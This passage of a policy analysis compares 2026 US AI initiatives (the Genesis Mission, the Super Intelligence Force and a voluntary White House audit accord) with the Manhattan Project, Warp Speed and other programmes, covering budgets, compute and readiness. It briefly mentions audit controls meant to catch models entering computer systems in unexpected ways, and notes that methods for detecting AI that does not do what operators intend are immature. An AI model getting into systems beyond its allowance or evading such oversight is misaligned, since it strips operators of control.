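The department invited proposals in March 2026, received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and selected 278 projects in July. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Companies also take part in projects they don't lead, because large teams had to include a private partner. In all, 157 companies are involved, more than the number of universities.

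The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Another, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in a day. Planners could use it to find combinations of storms, breakdowns and high demand that would cause blackouts. In October the department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and a few smaller ones, bringing the total to 297. One of the 12 is a computer model of the tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building near Boston (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

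The July selections were not final. The department still had to negotiate each award, and it reserved the right to withdraw any of them before paying.

IFP supports Genesis but thinks it is trying to do too much, noting that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". The department drew most of its 26 challenges from work already under way at its laboratories. The challenges range from fusion and water forecasts to nuclear clean-up and digitising old records. The department's call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched them. IFP wants the department to choose a handful of challenges and give each a measurable target. It also wants the department to decide whether the challenges or the platform should come first, since building a general tool for thousands of scientists is a different job from cutting the cost of nuclear clean-up.

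The department has instead expanded its list, and by November it had 33 challenges and 20 participating agencies. IFP had foreseen that keeping the list short would be politically difficult. The national laboratories are spread across the country, so a shorter list would disappoint some of them and the legislators who represent them, whose votes Gil needs. A longer list wins him more supporters but makes it harder for him to tell Congress what the money will buy.

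The longer list is partly defensible because Genesis resembles the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) more than it resembles the bomb project. But the armed services wanted OSRD's results, and only some of the Genesis challenges have users like that, such as NNSA for weapons parts. Others, such as predicting the behaviour of living systems, have no particular user for the results.

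A few challenges already meet IFP's standard. The nuclear energy challenge aims to halve the time it takes to build a plant and cut operating costs by more than half. A related programme, Quantum Genesis, has a goal that anyone will be able to check. In September the department launched a $215 million effort under it to get, by 2028, a quantum computer that can correct its own errors and do useful science.

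### The Super Intelligence Force

Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force deals with AI in general. In an order signed on 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so it covers software that sorts post as well as the machines much smarter than people that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

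Trump announced the Force a few days later in a post on his social network, Truth Social. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
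- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

They report to the president and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This reporting line is shorter than Groves's was, or than General Guetlein's is at Golden Dome. But Guetlein has operational control of the Missile Defense Agency, whereas Trump put no agency or programme under the Force. He asked it to coordinate the government's AI work and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

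Trump's post did not mention any legal powers, and a president can't create new ones over private companies by announcing a task force. The four leaders can use the powers of their own offices. Michael's department can decide whose AI to buy, and Ferguson's can sue companies that deceive consumers. If the four agreed on a demand, an AI company would have good reason to listen. But each leader would have to act under laws written for other purposes, none of which lets them order a company to stop training a model.

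Neither Wright nor Gil belongs to the Force. Kratsios is the main link between the two bodies, since he leads Genesis from the White House and attended the Force's meeting with AI companies in December.

### The White House accord

That meeting was about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is older than the Force. Trump and six companies announced the accord on 29 September, the day he signed the order on terminology. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by each company's board.

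The accord is voluntary. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The September text had no dates, but the Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines when they met on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

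The controls are supposed to check, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Force and the companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

The design resembles American financial regulation, which Clayton oversaw as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A listed company keeps internal controls over its accounts, hires an outside auditor to check them, and has independent directors who supervise the auditor. This works reasonably well because the law supports every step. Auditors compare the accounts with published rules, a separate board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

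The accord has no comparable enforcement. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, who have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines that do exist are in an awkward order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Their directors are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, when there will be little to review.

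Still, the Force got six competitors to accept common dates about nine weeks after they had signed, much faster than Congress would normally pass a law. The agreement may also be more enforceable than it looks. The FTC has treated broken public promises about privacy as deception, and Ferguson could try the same argument against a company that advertised an audit it never carried out. But that argument applies only to false statements, so it would not help if a company honestly announced that it was leaving the accord.

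### Which of the seven features each has

| Feature of the Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | No, except in a few challenges | No |
| A government buyer | Only for weapons and other government work | No |
| Basic science largely settled | In some fields | Does not apply, because it does no research |
| One head with first claim on resources | One head, but no first claim | No, it has four leaders |
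| Money to match | No | No announced budget |
| Parallel approaches | To a limited extent | No |
| Secrecy | Only for classified work | No |

Genesis has many projects at once, but most of them address different problems. Groves's enrichment plants all worked towards the same material, but if the grid project at Brookhaven fails, the fusion project near Boston can't replace it. The 12 larger awards include some competing approaches to the same goal, such as efforts to improve quantum computers, but Gil has not organised the mission as a whole this way.

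The science is furthest along where researchers already have plenty of clean data. Gil told Wilkinson that making the government's existing datasets usable by AI would still take a huge amount of work. Money can help with that work. But even with good data, a working fusion plant or a full model of a living cell also requires knowledge that nobody has yet.

Secrecy varies by project. Users of the platform must follow classification rules, and some of the challenges concern nuclear weapons. But *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in August the department asked researchers and companies to help it plan a set of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such models, including scientists in China, so releasing them fits a programme meant to spread useful tools much better than one meant to keep a decisive weapon from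 a rival.

Gil's authority is also narrower than his title suggests. Under the order, each agency keeps its own legal powers and budget, so he can't move NASA's money to a project at Oak Ridge. The order lacks the DX priority rating that the US-China commission requested in 2024. The six companies in the accord have far more money than the department and are buying the same chips and power equipment. They also still decide for themselves which models to train.

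## What separated success from failure, and how AGI compares

The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force lack most of the Manhattan Project's seven features. Most earlier programmes did too, but the missing features differed, so comparing the programmes gives some idea of which features matter most.

| Programme | Defined product | Government buyer | Science largely settled | One head | Money to match | Parallel approaches | Secrecy | Special powers | Delivered |
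|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Granted: discretionary money, priority for materials | Yes |
| War on Cancer, from 1971 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Refused: independent authority. Granted: bypass budget | Partly, decades later |
| Project Independence and synfuels, 1973–86 | Partly | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Refused: $100 billion investment fund, board to override permit delays | No |
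| Fusion, from 1980 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | None sought | No |
| Clean energy, from 2007 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Granted: ARPA-E's freedom to choose projects | Partly |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–93 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Granted: direct line to the defence secretary | No |
| Roadside bombs, 2006–16 | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Granted: flexible fund | Partly |
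| Warp Speed, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Two | Yes | Yes | No | Granted: priority orders, contracts outside the usual rules | Yes |
| Golden Dome, from 2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Uncertain | Unclear | Partly | Granted: direct line to the deputy secretary | Too early |
| Genesis Mission, from 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | None new | Too early |

Some of these entries are debatable. Synthetic fuels are rated "mostly" for science because South Africa was already making petrol from coal, but Union Oil's shale plant never ran properly.

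Only the atomic bomb and the Covid-19 vaccines had a defined product, a government buyer and mostly settled science. Each of the other programmes lacked at least one of these. Synfuel companies could make fuel but had no buyer willing to pay what it cost. The Strategic Defense Initiative had a buyer, but the physics it depended on was not settled. JIEDDO, the Pentagon's office for countering roadside bombs, had a buyer and much of the technology, but its opponents kept changing the bombs it had to defeat.

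Some of the campaigns that disappointed also had successes, such as the oil reserve and the armoured trucks. Both were well-defined products with a government buyer. They are useful evidence because they came from the same governments and crises as the disappointments.

A single head and secrecy look less essential, since Warp Speed had two leaders and was launched publicly in the Rose Garden. Money and authority could not make up for missing science in the Strategic Defense Initiative, which had a general in charge, several technical routes and about $30 billion.

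Special powers were easiest to get in wartime or a pandemic, and for offices that bought things for the government. Congress refused the three largest civilian requests in the table: the cancer authority, Ford's investment fund and Carter's Energy Mobilization Board. Each would have taken decisions away from existing agencies, congressional committees or states.

### The Congressional Research Service's comparison

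In 2008 Congress was considering at least six energy bills of the kind Forbes had introduced, three of them named after the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Stine, writing for the Congressional Research Service, compared both projects with federal energy research and updated the figures in June 2009.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Energy research, 1975–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion | $98 billion | $40 billion |
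| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Threat | An enemy atomic bomb | Soviet leadership in space | Insecure and expensive oil |
| Goal | Build a bomb | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | Varied, marketable and clean sources of energy |
| Customer | Government | Government | Private buyers |

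At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of GDP, but Apollo took more than twice as large a share of the federal budget, because the war had made the budget much larger relative to the economy. Stine calculated that Congress would have had to quadruple spending on energy research to match Apollo's share of GDP. Instead, the Energy Department's spending on research and demonstration fell from 0.14% of GDP in 1979 to 0.07% in 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation*.

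Stine's tests of goal and customer match two of the seven features. Her test of threat is not among the seven, and it mainly helps explain whether a program gets funded. She considered the threat behind energy research largely economic and expected the danger from climate change to be gradual, and neither frightened legislators for long.

She also noticed that funding for all three programmes rose and then fell quickly. If a crisis keeps money flowing for only a few years, it most helps programmes that can finish in that time. Groves could finish that quickly, but when fusion's budget peaked in 1977, even the most hopeful planners expected to need until 1990.

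### Limits of the evidence

Eight older programmes and two new ones can't prove much about what makes such programmes succeed. Seven features that are each either present or absent allow 128 combinations, and ten programmes can cover at most ten of them, so several explanations fit the record equally well. Warp Speed, for example, had settled science, a guaranteed buyer, plenty of money and a frightened public all at once, so we can't tell whether it would have succeeded without one of them.

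The table also leaves out most of the calls. Wellerstein's news alert turned up a new one almost every week, and few of those led to an institution to study. A list of famous programmes therefore makes the slogan look more effective than it usually is. The seven features also favour the Manhattan Project, because they come from its history.

Hindsight most affects the judgement of whether the science was ready. If the spike protein had been the wrong vaccine target, historians might now describe Warp Speed as another programme that started too soon.

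For most of these programmes, nobody knows what would have happened without them. Smoking would have declined without the National Cancer Act, and Pfizer would probably have finished its trial without Warp Speed. Whether a programme looks like a success also depends on when people judge it. Bailar and Smith called the cancer effort a qualified failure in 1986, five years before the death rate began to fall. The United States missed Nixon's 1980 energy target but became a net exporter of petroleum 40 years later, for reasons that had little to do with him.

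The evidence shows more clearly what money and authority can't fix than what guarantees success. So for AGI, the most important features to check are the product, the buyer and the science.

### Defining and buying AGI

Groves's scientists could tell that their bomb worked when they tested it in New Mexico. An official who ordered AI "as good as people at nearly all mental tasks" would have to decide which people to compare it with, which tasks to include and how many failures to allow. AI systems can beat specialists at one job but fail at an easier one, so two careful examiners might disagree by years about when the contractor had finished.

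Officials could order something easier to measure than AGI, such as a training run of a given size, but the resulting model might not be AGI. They could instead list jobs the system must do, which is closer to the goal, but a contractor could train the system only for those jobs.

If the purpose is to stay ahead of China, the project has no finished product. A lead lasts only until China catches up, and then the project has to start again. Missile defence had a similar problem.

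AI companies already have paying customers, unlike most clean energy companies in the 2000s. This makes AGI more likely to arrive without a government project but gives the government less influence. Groves was the only customer for plutonium and could tell DuPont what to make. A Pentagon official who asks an AI company to delay a model has to compete with the company's other customers, who want the model now.

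The government could still be the main buyer of things that ordinary customers won't pay for, such as protection against foreign spies. It could commit in advance to buying secure data centres, or tools for checking what a model will do, as Warp Speed did with vaccines. Such a programme would be much narrower than a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### Is the science settled?

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asks how anyone could tell that AGI was close enough for a crash programme to work. It points out that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at the same time.

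Levin and Maas call this property of a problem its "surface area". A problem with a small surface area needs a series of insights, each depending on the one before, so hiring more people does little to speed it up. Once the surface area is large enough, a field reaches what they call the runway, a period in which a huge engineering effort could finish the job within several years. They saw three possibilities for AGI:

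- The field has not reached the runway because it still needs basic discoveries. In 2020 they thought this most likely.
- The field is already on the runway, and making existing kinds of AI much larger will be enough.
- There is no runway. One last idea, cheap to apply, will suddenly turn existing systems into AGI, and a crash programme would not have helped.

They judged this partly by how companies behaved. In 2020 no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. They also thought an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be effectively beyond the private sector.

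By that test, the field has moved a long way. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five companies expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026. But investors can be wrong about timing. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, when investors overbuilt railways even though the technology was real. Data centres can also make money without AGI.

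AI's current abilities are better evidence. By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and they could often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of the remaining work to make AI more capable looks like engineering, which suggests that the field is ready, or nearly ready, for a Manhattan Project-style effort.

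The science of controlling powerful AI lags behind the well-advanced science of building it. Researchers still have only imperfect methods for making such a system do what its operators intend, and for detecting when it doesn't. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, so Groves could treat building it and controlling it as mostly separate jobs. A government that wanted AGI it could safely command would need both sciences.

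#### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The US government has misjudged how close a technology was to being ready before. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $100 million a year on it for a decade. Its managers hoped to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech. They planned to demonstrate a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

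Levin and Maas describe the programme as a pursuit of "what we would now call AGI". This somewhat overstates its aim, since the demonstrations were three particular military tools, though the managers did expect the same underlying advances to serve all three. Levin and Maas think DARPA had only a primitive idea of what AGI would require and wrongly believed it was on the runway.

The vehicle learned to follow roads at low speed but had trouble with shadows and changing light. In the late 1980s new managers cut the work on AI, and the programme shifted towards building faster computers. It left useful research on speech recognition and on computers with many processors. It had military customers and fairly clear demonstrations but lacked the science, much as the Strategic Defense Initiative did. Even spending on the scale of the atomic bomb project, about $17 billion a year in the mid-1980s,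 would probably not have changed that, because the chips of the time were far too slow for the methods that work today.

Strategic Computing was mainly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. It isn't clear that anyone at the time called the programme a Manhattan Project, and "moonshot-style" is Levin and Maas's later description. The programme is therefore a precedent for a national push towards machine intelligence, but not necessarily for calling one a Manhattan Project.

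Levin and Maas take little comfort from this failure. They argue that even if governments make ten such attempts and nine are premature, the tenth still matters.

### The bomb's share of today's economy

Fortune's *U.S. debt now equals the whole economy* (2026) puts the US economy at about $32 trillion. The bomb's peak share of GDP would now come to:

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

Official figures give a similar answer. *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026), from the Federal Reserve's FRED database, puts GDP at $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows output growing at an annual rate of 6.2% a year later, before adjusting for inflation. A full year of growth at that rate would bring the economy to $33 trillion, 0.4% of which is $132 billion.

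This is more than three times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost, because the economy has grown far more than prices have. Both methods are valid. The inflation-adjusted figure measures what the project's budget would buy today, and the share of GDP measures the share of the country's resources that went to the project.

For comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) puts the White House's request for all federal research and development in fiscal 2026 at $181.4 billion.

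| Annual amount | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Senate's proposed cap on Genesis spending, fiscal 2027 | 0.5 |
| 0.4% of GDP, the peak share for the bomb and for Apollo | 128 |
| All federal research and development, fiscal 2026 request | 181 |
| Capital spending by five technology companies, 2026 | up to 828 |
| US defence spending, current fiscal year | about 1,000 |

A Manhattan Project for AGI on the original scale would therefore cost about $128 billion. That is about 270 times what the Senate would allow Genesis, but less than a sixth of what the five companies plan to invest. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, each more than the project would cost. Only SpaceX's budget, at up to $88 billion, is smaller. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four companies spent more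 than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which is a rate of $128 billion about every eight weeks.

The comparison makes the companies' effort look slightly larger than it is. Their totals include warehouses, rockets and data centres abroad, which is partly why the totals exceed the forecast of nearly $600 billion for AI investment in the United States. Much of the equipment is also used to serve customers and never to train a new model.

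#### What a national project could train

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how large a training run the government could organise. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, concluded in July 2025 that a national project could carry out a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That was about 500 times the largest run up to then, and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One of their two methods works as follows:

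1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years. This is 0.8% of GDP, the peak share for the whole of NASA during Apollo and double the share for the bomb. A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware.
2. Chips give 30% more computing for each dollar every year, so the second and third years' money buys 1.3 and 1.69 times as much as the first year's. Altogether the project gets what about $780 billion would have bought at the start.
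3. Each dollar buys 22 billion operations a second, or twice that with less precise arithmetic.
4. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their full speed. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The other method extrapolates Nvidia's chip sales and assumes that one project gets most of the chips. It gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, and the headline figure lies between the two estimates. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the first method's estimate would halve to about 6 × 10²⁸.

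Berg and Ho thought the electricity needs were manageable. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They also suggested taking power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. This is doubtful, because the act no longer lets officials requisition property.

The paper itself gives reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might both start a national project and cut off its chips. Researchers also need months of smaller experiments before they can risk a very large run, and money does little to shorten that work. Since nobody has started such a project, it can no longer meet the end-of-2027 date.

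Companies are already investing more than three times the annual sum that Berg and Ho assumed for the government, so their estimate of the effect of combining existing computing is more useful today. If the government added no money but put the country's AI computing under one organisation, the largest project would have four or five times as much computing, which they put at about a year's progress. But many of the chips are serving customers, whose payments help to buy the next ones. A government that took the chips would have to replace some of that income.

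### Who could run it, and could they keep it secret?

When the Army gave Groves the job, there was no uranium enrichment industry, and he built one. The head of an AGI project would find an existing industry, with staff and chips under contract to competing companies. Neither Gil nor the Super Intelligence Force can tell those companies what to train. A general with Guetlein's authority could direct Pentagon programmes, but these don't include the leading models.

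A priority order can redirect chips, but it can't make researchers stay in their jobs. In 1942 scientists joined Groves because they feared a German bomb. AI researchers who thought a government project was unwise could resign, and many could afford to. The project's head would probably have to be someone they respected, or work closely with such a person, as Groves did with Oppenheimer.

A single head would also leave the country with fewer parallel approaches. Groves could direct the whole project and still pursue several routes because he funded them all. AI companies now try different methods without central direction, and a merger large enough to gain a year of computing would end much of that variety. But the variety may be narrower than it looks, because most of the leading companies train large neural networks on similar chips. A basic flaw in that approach could affect all of them.

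Harris and Harris concluded that an AGI project's power use would reveal its existence. Its spending would be another clue. Groves hid his spending from Congress, but the $828 billion figure comes from what companies told their shareholders. If several of them suddenly stopped reporting on their data centres, foreign governments would notice.

Officials would have a better chance of protecting the models themselves and the methods used to train them. Even that would be difficult, because Chinese intelligence has probably had access to the laboratories for years. It would also conflict with the companies' business, which depends on letting the public use their models.

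### Offices or command?

One reading is that calls for an AGI Manhattan Project will lead to what such calls usually have, which is offices with modest budgets. Congress never created the AGI programme that its China commission requested in 2024, and it is still arguing over less than half a billion dollars for Genesis. Even military priorities are struggling to get funding. By late October, Pentagon officials and congressional staff were reportedly working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion in place of a $1.5 trillion defence request that includes Golden Dome, because Republican leaders lacked the votes for the full amount (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP*).

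The government may also see no need to take charge. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, finds it plausible that heavy investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But it argues that a government takeover would follow only if the government couldn't get what it needs by paying for it. The Pentagon depends on SpaceX to launch satellites but has not nationalised the company.

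The other reading is that AI differs from the earlier cases in ways that could give the president real control over the project. The fusion effort failed for lack of appropriations, but private investors have already paid for most of what an AGI project would need, so a president could do a lot before asking Congress for money.

Existing law would help. The Defense Production Act lets the president set priorities and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. In April 2020 officials used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves in the country. The government also decides which chips companies may export, and it buys from many AI companies. The courts would limit what the president could do, as they did when Truman seized the steel mills, but a lawsuit might outlast the emergency.

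AGI has so far lacked an emergency like the pandemic deaths that took Warp Speed from a briefing to a presidential launch in five weeks. Situational Awareness predicted that "somewhere around 26/27 or so" the mood in Washington would turn sombre and officials would ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. At the end of 2026, officials are paying much more attention to AI companies but have obtained only a voluntary accord on audits. That is weak support for the forecast, though 2027 is still to come.

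A financial crisis could also lead the government to take stakes in AI companies. Four of the five companies spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations generated, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, and some are borrowing or raising money to keep building. If investors lost confidence, the companies might ask the government for help. The government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 in exchange for such help. Similar stakes in AI companies would give officials influence over them even if no one had planned a national project.

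Without a shock of either kind, the likelier result is more offices and small budgets. Even after a shock, an order to build AGI would run into every problem described here, from defining the product to keeping the researchers. Orders to guard a model, cut off a foreign customer or give the military first use of certain chips would be easier for the president because they need no new science and very little money. Executive command over AI, if it comes, is therefore more likely to begin with restrictions on companies than with a new laboratory like Los Alamos.
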